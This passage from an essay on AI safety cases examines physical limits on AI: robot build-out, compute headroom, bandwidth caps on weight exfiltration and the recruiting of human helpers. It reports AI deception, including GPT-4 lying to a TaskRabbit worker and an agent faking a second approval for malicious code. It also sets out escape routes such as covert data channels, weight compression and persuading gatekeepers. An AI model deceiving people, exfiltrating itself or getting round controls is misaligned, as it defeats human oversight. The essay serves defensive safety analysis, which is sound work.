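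A smarter manager could shorten some of this, since Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion. They also mostly leave out robots that help build more robots.

### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion is a period in which machines make more machines with little or no human labour, so that production grows faster and faster. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast production could grow. Binder starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also control robots.

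Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machines, and the makers of those machines need steel. If robots replace the workers, the economy can produce everything it needs to expand, including its own labour. Binder calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. With 2017 production methods, physical output would double about every year. With construction delays included, it would still double in well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

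The first doubling is slower, because the economy starts with few robots. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again two years later, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units. This rise is faster than in Denain and Rivière's figures for humanoids, but Binder counts robots of every shape and assumes they help with the work.

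Money would probably not be the obstacle. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At 30% of a person's efficiency it would take 20 weeks, which is still very quick for a factory machine.

A serious objection is that robots may not be able to do some jobs. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because people can move from the other 19. This is Amdahl's law again, with p = 0.95. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that ceiling in a little over four years. If people had to do one task in five, the ceiling would be only fivefold. The reply also assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs and live near them, but chip fab work requires skills that take years to learn.

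Binder's claim that hardware is not the bottleneck fits the Chinese report fairly well. The professor in that report lists decision-making, stability and handling unexpected events as the main problems, and better AI could help with all three. But robots that need a different hand for each job are some evidence against Binder's claim.

Long construction times matter less if builders can choose equipment that is quicker to build. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. An economy that doubles every year grows 32-fold during the five years a nuclear reactor takes to build, so it would do better with solar panels that start producing within months, even if they wear out sooner.

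Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week. Growing from 10 million robots to a billion would take nearly seven years at one doubling a year, but under seven weeks at one a week. Bacteria can copy themselves in minutes, but nobody knows how to build a general-purpose factory that does so. Binder's annual figure, which assumes no new technology, is a better basis for planning, though a safety case that has to hold for decades would need to consider the faster doubling times.

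### How much infrastructure a more capable AI would need

The same construction delays could slow AI itself. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models AI that helps develop its successors and asks when software would outpace the infrastructure. The paper defines physical headroom, F, as the computing capacity available when the software first reaches AGI, divided by the capacity that AGI needs. If F is below 1, the software exists but there isn't yet enough computing capacity to run it.

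Burtsev assumes that superintelligence, far beyond human ability, needs 100 times as much computing capacity as AGI. He also assumes that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28%. The infrastructure is then ready for superintelligence after

**ln(100/F) / 0.25 years**

In the scenario he uses, the software alone takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. The last column below replaces his growth rate with Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run a model grows 3.4-fold a year.

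| Headroom at AGI (F) | Years until infrastructure is ready, at 28% growth a year | Years at 3.4-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 19.6 | 4.0 |

With a headroom of 8, the infrastructure is ready before the software. With a headroom of 2, the infrastructure delays superintelligence by almost four years. With a headroom of 0.75, it delays AGI by about a year and superintelligence by nearly eight years.

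Burtsev presents these numbers as illustrations, and the last column shows how much they depend on the growth rate. If capacity keeps growing as fast as Epoch estimates, the infrastructure never delays superintelligence in this scenario. The limit matters more if software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months, so even with 3.4-fold growth and a headroom of 8, the infrastructure would add more than a year and a half. However, software that improved so quickly might need much less than 100 times the capacity.

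### The equipment AI runs on

AI also depends on people to run power stations, repair cooling systems and replace broken chips. An AI that disabled or killed those people before it had a substitute for them would soon stop running.

Electricity would fail first, because a data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for one to three days. Chips last much longer. Meta recorded 220 faults in chips or their memory over 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, a rate of about 9% of the chips a year. Even if every such fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced any, half would still work after seven years.

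This dependence would last until robots could replace the people who run the energy system. Roughly 70 million people work in the world's energy industry. A robot running around the clock works about four times as many hours as a person, so around 17 million robots could replace them if they worked as well as people. Building that many would take two to three years at the production rate Denain and Rivière think plausible for the end of 2030. If the robots were only 30% as efficient as people, it would take roughly six to eleven years. These are crude estimates, but they suggest that an AI would need people to run the energy system until some time in the 2030s, even if capable robot software arrived soon.

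An AI might not need the whole system. One rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, which roughly 2,000 solar panels and a large set of batteries could supply. A few robots could perhaps maintain this equipment for years, but they could not make new chips. Chip factories rely on thousands of suppliers. One of these, the Dutch company ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it sold 44 of those machines in 2024.

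The dependence discourages only an AI that plans ahead and cares about its own future. It does little to stop one that makes a mistake or one following a criminal's instructions. An AI can also do a great deal of harm while people keep the power on, and they may keep it on because someone pays them to.

### Harms that need no new equipment

How much protection slow equipment provides depends on the harm:

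| Harm | New physical capacity it needs | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, stealing data, breaking into networks | None | Compute and the victims' defences |
| Sabotaging a factory or power grid through its own controls | None | Access to the controls |
| Making a biological or chemical weapon | Little, since suitable equipment already exists | Growth and reaction times, materials, skill |
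| Running an economy or an army without people | Millions of robots and the factories to make them | Construction times and scarce parts |

Robot statistics are good evidence about the last row of the table but provide almost no evidence about the first two. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the simulated company network needed no actuator. For weapons, a global shortage of equipment is unlikely to help, so protection has to come from the time each step takes and from laboratories and suppliers choosing whom to serve.

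Sabotage can do physical damage quickly because the victim has already built the equipment. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely operating the power companies' own switches. The companies restored power within about six hours, mostly by sending workers to the substations to close the switches by hand.

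## People as a way round physical limits

Ukraine's power companies restored supply in 2015 because they could send people to close the switches. People are by far the most plentiful general-purpose actuators. About 3.5 billion people have jobs, compared with 5 million industrial robots, and most can carry a box or unlock a door. Some also control other limits, because they set quotas, approve purchases or hold signing keys.

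### The TaskRabbit test

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center team that later became METR tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. During the test, a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, blocked the model. The model asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

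A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser, which GPT-4 could not do, though people often retell this as something the model did alone. The episode was a single conversation, so it gives no success rate. The testers concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself.

The worker did no physical work. The puzzle was a restriction, and the worker lifted it. An AI could use people for either purpose, and it could recruit them in four ways:

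| Route | Physical work | Lifting a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Paying someone who knows the client is an AI | Restocking a shop | Opening an account for the AI in their own name |
| Paying someone who doesn't know | Collecting a parcel | Solving a CAPTCHA |
| Persuading someone of a cause | Carrying a drive out of a building | Raising a quota because the model "deserves" it |
| Deceiving someone | Connecting a cable on a forged work order | Approving a false invoice |

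The routes can overlap. In the TaskRabbit test, the model deceived someone who expected payment.

### Agents that hire

In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the test, restocked the shelves on request for an hourly fee and knew that the requests came from an AI. The shop lost money, partly because customers persuaded the model to give them discounts.

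RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, offers the same kind of help from strangers. Software can post a job there on its own, and the platform holds the payment until someone has done the work. Its operators claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and more than 787,000 profiles by December. Creating a profile doesn't commit anyone to taking a job, so probably far fewer people would turn up for one.

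For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 job listings that were public on February 20. Clients had posted 99 of them, about a third, through software channels. A person can use the same channels, so this doesn't prove that an AI chose to post them, but some arrived in rapid bursts or reused a template across accounts, which suggests automation. The site labelled all 99 clients as human, so a worker there can't tell which of the first two routes they are on.

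The median pay was $25 per worker. Most listings were harmless, but Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse, several of which would help someone get past a restriction. Eight listings involved fraudulent accounts or credentials, paying a median of $13 per worker for up to 100 workers at a time. Four offered a median of $60 an hour to stand in for another person. One offered $60 for help with the one-time codes that protect logins.

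The site had plenty of willing workers in February. Its listings had drawn almost 51,000 applications for 12,049 places, but clients had apparently filled only 295 of those places. One of the researchers applied for a small job, did it and never heard back.

The site could screen out some abuse. Seven simple rules flagged 52 listings, only one of them wrongly. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same listings by hand, so they would probably do worse on new ones. The rules would also miss a harmful job that a client had split into errands that each looked harmless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that filters need to check for such combinations. It also notes that the RentAHuman figures need to be replicated on other platforms, and that nobody has settled who is liable when an agent's instructions are unlawful.

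### Agents that persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in total. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Participants were not told which kind of persuader they had. The table shows how far each kind moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

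| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

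The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. The effect on a new donation had disappeared after four and a half months.

The experiments are weak evidence about whether an AI could recruit someone for an act that is harmful or requires personal sacrifice. Nobody in them risked a job or a prison sentence, and the donors gave away money they had only just received. People who agree with a policy may still be unwilling to break a rule for it. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a stranger contacted by an AI could ignore the message.

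But a recruiter needs to persuade only a few unusual people, not the average person, and experiments of this size can't rule out that such people exist. If one person in 10,000 would agree to something drastic, a sample of 6,923 would have an even chance of including no one like that. Romance fraud shows that some people will hand over their savings to a stranger after enough messages.

Compute barely limits the search for such people. The AI in Hackenburg's policy experiments wrote about 2,550 tokens per conversation, so a rack that produces 35 billion tokens a day could supply the text for over 13 million conversations a day. People willing to spend 14 minutes reading and replying are the scarce resource. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI also has to pass the identity checks on the platforms where it would meet them.

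### People who hold the keys

A model that relies on people for physical work needs more of them as the work grows, but to lift a restriction it may need only one person with the right authority, for a minute. For example, if an engineer raises the cap on a data link from 1 Mbit/s to 100 Mbit/s, stealing a 500 GB model takes 11 hours instead of 46 days.

Criminals already work this way. In 2023 hackers got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk and posing as an employee, and the attack cost it about $100 million. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. Both attacks worked by deceiving employees who thought they were doing their jobs, with no need to bribe them or win them over to a cause.

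There is much less evidence on persuading a gatekeeper who knows they are dealing with an AI. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in text chats with volunteers who were sure they would never let it out. He persuaded the first two to release it. In three later games, with more money at stake, he succeeded once. He never published the conversations, the imprisonment was only role-played, and five games are too few to estimate a success rate, but the volunteers did know that he would try to persuade them to release the AI.

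The usual defence is to require two people to approve a change, but their mistakes may be correlated. A forged message from the chief executive could fool both, and the second approval would then add little protection.

People outside the developer can also be gatekeepers. For example, account sellers recruit people who lift a restriction by passing identity checks.

### What recruits cost, and who might talk

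In the example of the million files, a model with too few chips got 1,000 people to search 900 files each. If a file takes ten minutes, each person works 150 hours, and at $25 an hour the search costs $3.75 million. Renting the 600 missing chips for a month would cost $1.1 to $1.7 million at the prices Air and colleagues found in May. People are therefore a poor substitute for chips when the job is thinking, but they are worth the money for things chips can't do, such as moving objects and giving permission. An AI that persuades or deceives people into helping can avoid paying wages, but it has to work to find those people.

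People also work at their own speed, however fast the model runs. Someone has to see a job, accept it and travel to the site. As with incubators, adding more people doesn't speed up a series of jobs in which each depends on the one before.

Every additional person might also report what is going on. If each person the AI approaches has a probability r of reporting it, independently of the others, then for n people

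**chance that nobody reports = (1 − r)^n**

If each person's chance of reporting, r, is 1%, the chance that nobody reports is 90% with ten people, 37% with 100, and almost zero with 1,000. People who refuse to take part can also report. If only one person in 100 agrees to something plainly criminal, finding ten accomplices means approaching about 1,000 people. Even if r is only 0.1%, the chance that none of those 1,000 reports is 37%.

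This is probably the strongest protection against an AI that openly recruits for a harmful plan, but it is much weaker when each recruit sees only a harmless piece. Someone who photographs a shopfront for $25 has nothing to report, so r is close to zero and n can be large. A report also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do so before the Hugging Face break-in.

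A plan that needs millions of people can't stay secret, but it may not have to. Most energy workers, for example, do their jobs for ordinary wages without knowing who uses the electricity.

### Teaching a novice by text

Some work needs skills that a recruit doesn't have. A model can write instructions, but much laboratory skill is tacit: people learn it by doing and find it hard to put into words. If text can't convey such skill, an AI can't make every willing recruit competent to do the work.

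*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a demanding set of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

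So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the steps of each one. Pooling the results, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn such skills better by watching than by reading.

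AI helps novices far more with written and computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult experiment. According to METR (2026), before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

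The gap between success on paper and success in the laboratory does not seem to consist only of tacit skill, which better models can't supply. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues examined the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for one of the hardest tasks. In the original count, 56 people completed the planning stage, which involves no manual skill, but only 12 of them succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, not 21%. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

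The true rate at the bench could be lower than 41%, since the people with bad plans may also have been less skilled at lab work. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI's own studies found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, but that finding is hard to interpret without success rates for people who had no AI.

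Instruction is also moving beyond text. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system in which an AI watches an experiment through the wearer's goggles and gives guidance. If the AI can see a mistake as it happens, the novice doesn't have to notice and describe it. A recruiter could instead hire someone already trained, though a trained biologist is more likely to recognise a dangerous request and report it.

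### Does this limit weaken as models improve?

In the inequality work done ≤ R × e, R is supposed to stay the same when a better model arrives. But if R is the number of people who will help, a more persuasive model could raise it directly. On this argument, people don't belong among the fixed limits.

The argument is right about the number of willing helpers, but the experiments suggest that the increase may be slower than it implies. Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's advantage to volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and pace of a debater's messages, about 50 words every minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

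The amount of text an AI writes in a conversation can't grow much further, because people have to read it. At a normal speed of 240 words a minute, six replies of the AI's usual length take over seven minutes to read, about half of a typical conversation. Someone who spent the whole conversation reading could take in only about twice as much. A better model could still choose better arguments or targets, and nobody has shown where those gains would stop.

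Better models loosen some of the other constraints on recruiting, but not all of them. Better advice has already removed some of the skill barrier. Wages restrain a model less as it earns more, and a model that plans well may need fewer people and reveal less to each of them. But people still take as long as before to run an errand across town or read a page. Each person's hours are therefore a truly fixed limit, though a loose one because there are so many people.

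Hacking can also get round limits, including any that depend on a configuration file or someone else's locked server. But fixing a software flaw stops that particular attack on every machine with the fix, whereas training help desk staff only makes the next deception less likely to succeed. A company can protect itself better by taking the decision away from the help desk. If raising a data cap means physically replacing a part inside a guarded room, a persuasive message to one engineer is no longer enough, because the guards and anyone else in the room have a chance to ask why.

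## Using a physical limit in a safety case

Suppose a company sets up a guarded room of that kind with one rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The rack runs a secret model that the company trained from scratch, with a trillion weights stored at half a byte each. The only data link out of the room passes through a device that lets out at most 3 kbit/s, and changing that rate means replacing a part. The company uses the model for its own research and can manage with short, compressed answers. It wants to argue that running the model this way for 30 days is safe.

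The argument depends on one ratio:

**margin = least amount the harm needs / most the limit allows**

If the margin is above 1, the harm can't happen within the limit in the time allowed. The company also has to show that nothing gets round the limit.

### Working out the margin

The company first has to name a harm precisely enough to measure. The harm it chooses is that someone outside the room has a working copy of the weights by day 30. "Misuse of the model" would be too vague, because nobody can work out how many bits misuse requires.

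That wording does not cover distillation. In 30 days the link can carry about five million compressed answers of 1,000 tokens each, more than the 3.4 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February 2026. Anyone who kept those answers could train a rival model on them, so the company needs a separate argument about who receives them.

The company next needs to estimate the least data a thief would have to take. The weights take up 500 GB as stored, 144 GB with the best compression that Brown and colleagues tested, and 12.5 GB with the compression they think is possible. The company should use 12.5 GB, even though nobody has shown a working model at that size. Published tests show what thieves can already do, and the argument fails if thieves can compress the weights below the chosen figure within the month.

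At 3 kbit/s, the link can transmit 0.97 GB in 30 days, so the margin is 13. A company that used the stored size of the weights would have claimed a margin of over 500.

The margin of 13 covers only the link. The company also has to close every other route by which data could leave the room, or add that route's capacity to the total. In 2017, researchers at Ben-Gurion University got data out of an isolated computer by blinking its hard-drive light, at up to 4,000 bits per second. One such light visible through a window would raise the total to 7 kbit/s and cut the margin to 5.5. The company could accept the smaller margin or cover the window.

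Guards have to search everyone who leaves, because a memory card that weighs less than a gram can hold 1 TB, twice the size of the full weights. The company also has to keep people away from the device on the link, because if an accomplice raised the rate to 1 Mbit/s, 12.5 GB would leave in 28 hours.

### When the argument expires

Data that leaves the room accumulates from month to month. At full rate, the link lets out 12.5 GB in just under 13 months. Thieves may also get better at compression. Nobody has measured how fast this is happening, but if the smallest working copy shrinks sixfold a year, as the compute needed for training does, they would have enough data for a copy after about five and a half months. At 36-fold a year, the rate that METR's estimate for Anthropic's models would imply, it would take just under four months.

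The company could therefore approve 30 days and allow two renewals. Installing a new model would restart the count only if the company had trained it separately. If the new model were a lightly adjusted version of the old one, a thief with most of the old weights would need to steal only the changes.

Some events should end the approval early:

- Someone demonstrates a working copy with fewer than 0.1 bits per weight.
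- Anyone opens the device on the link without permission, or a meter outside the room records more than 3 kbit/s.
- A drive or memory card that has been in the room goes missing.
- An earlier version of the weights leaks from somewhere else.

### The same rack and a different harm

The company might also want to claim that the model can't break into a million company networks in those 30 days. That claim depends mainly on the chips. The table shows both margins, calculated first with measured figures and then with the best efficiency that seems plausible.

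| | Copying the weights out | Breaking into a million networks |
|---|---|---|
| Measured: least amount needed | 144 GB | 2.8 trillion tokens |
| Measured: most the limit allows | 0.97 GB | 310 billion tokens |
| **Measured: margin** | **148** | **9** |
| Best plausible: least amount needed | 12.5 GB | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Best plausible: most the limit allows | 0.97 GB | 1.7 trillion tokens |
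| **Best plausible: margin** | **13** | **0.65** |

For the networks, the best plausible case assumes that the tokens needed per attack fall by another 60%, as the cost did between OpenAI's last two models. It also assumes that the model splits its work into short prompts and that the chips reach their stated speed. Together, these assumptions turn a margin of 9 into a failure.

Even the figure of 1.1 trillion tokens may be far too high, because it assumes that the model attacks every network itself. In May 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program of less than 4 MB, copied itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. A program of that size would cross the 3 kbit/s link in about three hours, and the computers it infected would then carry out the remaining attacks. The limits on the chips and the link therefore can't support the claim about networks. The company would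 instead have to make sure that nothing the model sends can reach the internet unchecked.

### How Anthropic uses a bandwidth cap

AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this general type. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on Anthropic's pilot sabotage report by one of its co-authors, describes the report as the first document from a frontier developer that could reasonably count as a safety case about losing control of a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) extends that work. Its section on sabotage covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could cause a catastrophe by undermining the organisations that use it. Anthropic judges this risk to be "very low but not negligible".

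The section examines eight ways this could happen. In one, the model copies its own weights to an outside server and keeps itself running there. Anthropic gives five reasons for thinking this unlikely to end in catastrophe, and rates how much each contributes:

| Reason | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of the model inside the company would probably catch an attempt | Moderate |
| The model has no hidden goals that would make it try | Moderate |
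| An escaped copy could do only limited harm | Moderate |
| Security measures protect the weights | Weak |
| The model would struggle to fund itself and keep running | Weak |

The security measures include egress bandwidth controls, which Anthropic announced in May 2025. The February report lists these among ten controls, which also include approval by a second employee and a ban on unapproved software. Anthropic writes that none of its safeguards gives very strong assurance "in isolation", though it is reasonably confident in the combination. The controls aim to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not state hackers or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. An AI agent working on those systems would arguably be such an insider.

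The list of controls gives no rate for the bandwidth cap, whose stated purpose is to make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. A trillion weights take up 2 TB at the usual two bytes each, but they might fit in 12.5 GB if Brown and colleagues are right. Nobody can work out a margin without knowing the rate and the smallest size of a useful copy. The cap therefore works less as a limit than as another form of monitoring, which helps if an employee notices an unusual amount of outgoing data.

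Most of the argument depends on what Opus 4.6 could not do. For example, Anthropic trusts its monitoring because it expects the model to reveal any escape plan in its written reasoning and to fail visibly more often than it succeeds. Some of the evidence for these limits was already thin. Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted the automated tests of AI research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

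Three months after the report, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse in Palisade Research's test of hacking and self-copying. Finding somewhere to run is part of what a model would need to do to sustain itself, but the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could pay its own costs.

The February report is much better at identifying events that would put its conclusions in doubt. Its list includes a model of similar ability copying weights out, and a successor trained with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning.

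### The August report and METR's reviews

That spring, Anthropic introduced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated its risk as still very low but higher than that of its earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic had also rebuilt the argument around eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning without leaving traces in their reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the others would fail if this one did. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the argument about self-copying unconvincing. That argument depends on Anthropic catching the attempt and containing the damage, and he sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model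 2, a stronger model Anthropic keeps for internal use, would do little harm.

The physical part of the argument hardly changed. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that bandwidth limits are still among ten controls, and that the public version omits the caveats on six of them. Anthropic doesn't identify the six, so an outsider can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known weakness.

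The company expects weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It keeps adding data centres run by providers whose security varies, and attackers' models improve faster than defences do. Stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation also make theft more attractive to anyone who can no longer get what they want through an account, so tightening one limit can increase the pressure on another.

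The August report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors, about 133 million exchanges (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse, but it changed February's rating for that category from "very low" to "low". A bandwidth cap set in software could fail in the same way, and the safety case would still give the rate as 3 kbit/s when the real limit was whatever the cable could carry.

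METR has reviewed several parts of these reports. In March, it agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating for Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about the tests of the model's goals, because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. METR also said it would have been less confident in the rating if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That public use is useful evidence about Opus 4.6 but weak evidence about a successor.

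In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July. It also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already doubled the pace of progress, the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, any expiry date based on the old pace would be too late.

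*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Reviewers working on those terms can check the reasoning about a cap, but to inspect the physical limit itself, someone still has to visit the building and measure how much data gets out.

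### Which parts of a limit weaken

A cap built into hardware doesn't rise when the model improves. But the safety case also relies on the mechanism that enforces the cap, the people who can change it, and an estimate of the minimum amount of the capped resource needed to cause the harm. Greater model capability can make all three less reliable.

Enforcement of a limit can fail even when nothing attacks it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three break-ins by Claude models to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which was supposed to have no internet access.

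Two-person approval helps only if the second approver is a real person. In July the UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access during a hacking test. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account to fake approval of its own change. A guarded room makes this much harder because the second approver has to be there in person.

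The estimate is the hardest to protect, since no hardware can stop someone from finding a more efficient method. The company with the 3 kbit/s link could ask its best model to compress the weights as far as possible and base the estimate on the result. But a model trying to escape would have a reason to do badly, so the result would be reliable only if the company already trusted the model. Outside experts and older models can also try, and a large margin allows for some error in all the results.

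These weaknesses matter most when they coincide with weaknesses elsewhere in the safety case, the correlation Dung and Mai warn about. Someone who breaks into the company's network could defeat both a software cap and the monitoring that runs beside it, but the device in the guarded room would still work.

The exposed part differs from one kind of limit to another:

| Limit | What stays fixed | What weakens as models improve |
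|---|---|---|
| Chips in a room | The number of chips | The estimate of how much compute the harm needs, and the barriers to outside chips |
| Speed of a single stream | Memory speed and delays between chips | The estimate of how many steps must follow one another |
| Egress cap in hardware | Bits per second | The estimate of the smallest useful copy or message, and the loyalty and alertness of staff |
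| Quota or egress cap in software | Nothing, if someone can change the setting | The software, the passwords and the administrators |
| Expiring licence or throttle on a chip | The circuit | The secrecy of the signing key, or the detector that triggers the throttle |
| Laboratories and factories | Growth times and, to some extent, building times | The estimate of how many experiments or machines the harm needs, and outside suppliers' checks on customers |
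| Human helpers | The hours in each person's day | The number of people willing to help, and the skill they need |
| Energy needed to try every encryption key | The energy to erase a bit | The secrecy of the key, and confidence that the cipher has no shortcut |

### How far to trust physical limits

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues that software alone can't make AI safe. One reason is that checking a system's behaviour against its meaning is NP-complete even in simplified forms, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Another reason, from information theory, is that any written definition of an ambiguous idea such as harm must leave something out. Young therefore proposes limits that physical devices enforce regardless of the software's state.

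The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because many individual cases of an NP-complete problem are easy to solve. The second is stronger. The device on the 3 kbit/s link only counts bits, so it can work without a definition of harm. The safety case still needs that definition, because a margin has to be measured against a particular harm. The gaps that Young finds in rules for software therefore reappear in the first step of the argument, as distillation did in the example.

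Physical limits are useful in a safety case because people can design around them without predicting an AI's plan. Engineers can set a weight limit for a bridge without knowing where each lorry is going, because they know how much load the steel can bear. Similarly, nobody can predict the steps by which a very capable AI would build a business empire, but people can learn a lot about the computers and electricity it would need and design around those quantities.

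Unlike a lorry crossing a bridge, a capable adversary looks for whatever the engineers' calculation leaves out and attacks it. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret cryptographic keys by timing how long a computer took to use them. The mathematics of the ciphers was still sound, but it didn't account for timing. The blinking hard-drive light is the same sort of gap, and a highly capable model might find others that no researcher has thought of.

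This objection is a good reason to distrust any claim that a list of escape routes is complete, but it doesn't show that every limit has a way round it. Someone could equally say "the AI would think of something" about a brute-force search for a 256-bit key, which physics rules out. The company can put the objection to use by paying skilled attackers to get data out of the room by any route, then adding the capacity of each route they find to the total. With a margin of 13, the company could miss a route that carries several times as much as the link and still be right, whereas with a margin of 1.5, the data carried by one blinking light would be enough to break the argument.

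Hard limits could also apply to the whole industry. Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, proposes that governments cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, and a system's computing speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. Only a few companies make the chips, so he thinks governments could verify both caps without intrusive surveillance. He would also exempt developers from the strictest legal liability if they made a safety case, for example by showing that a system uses little compute.

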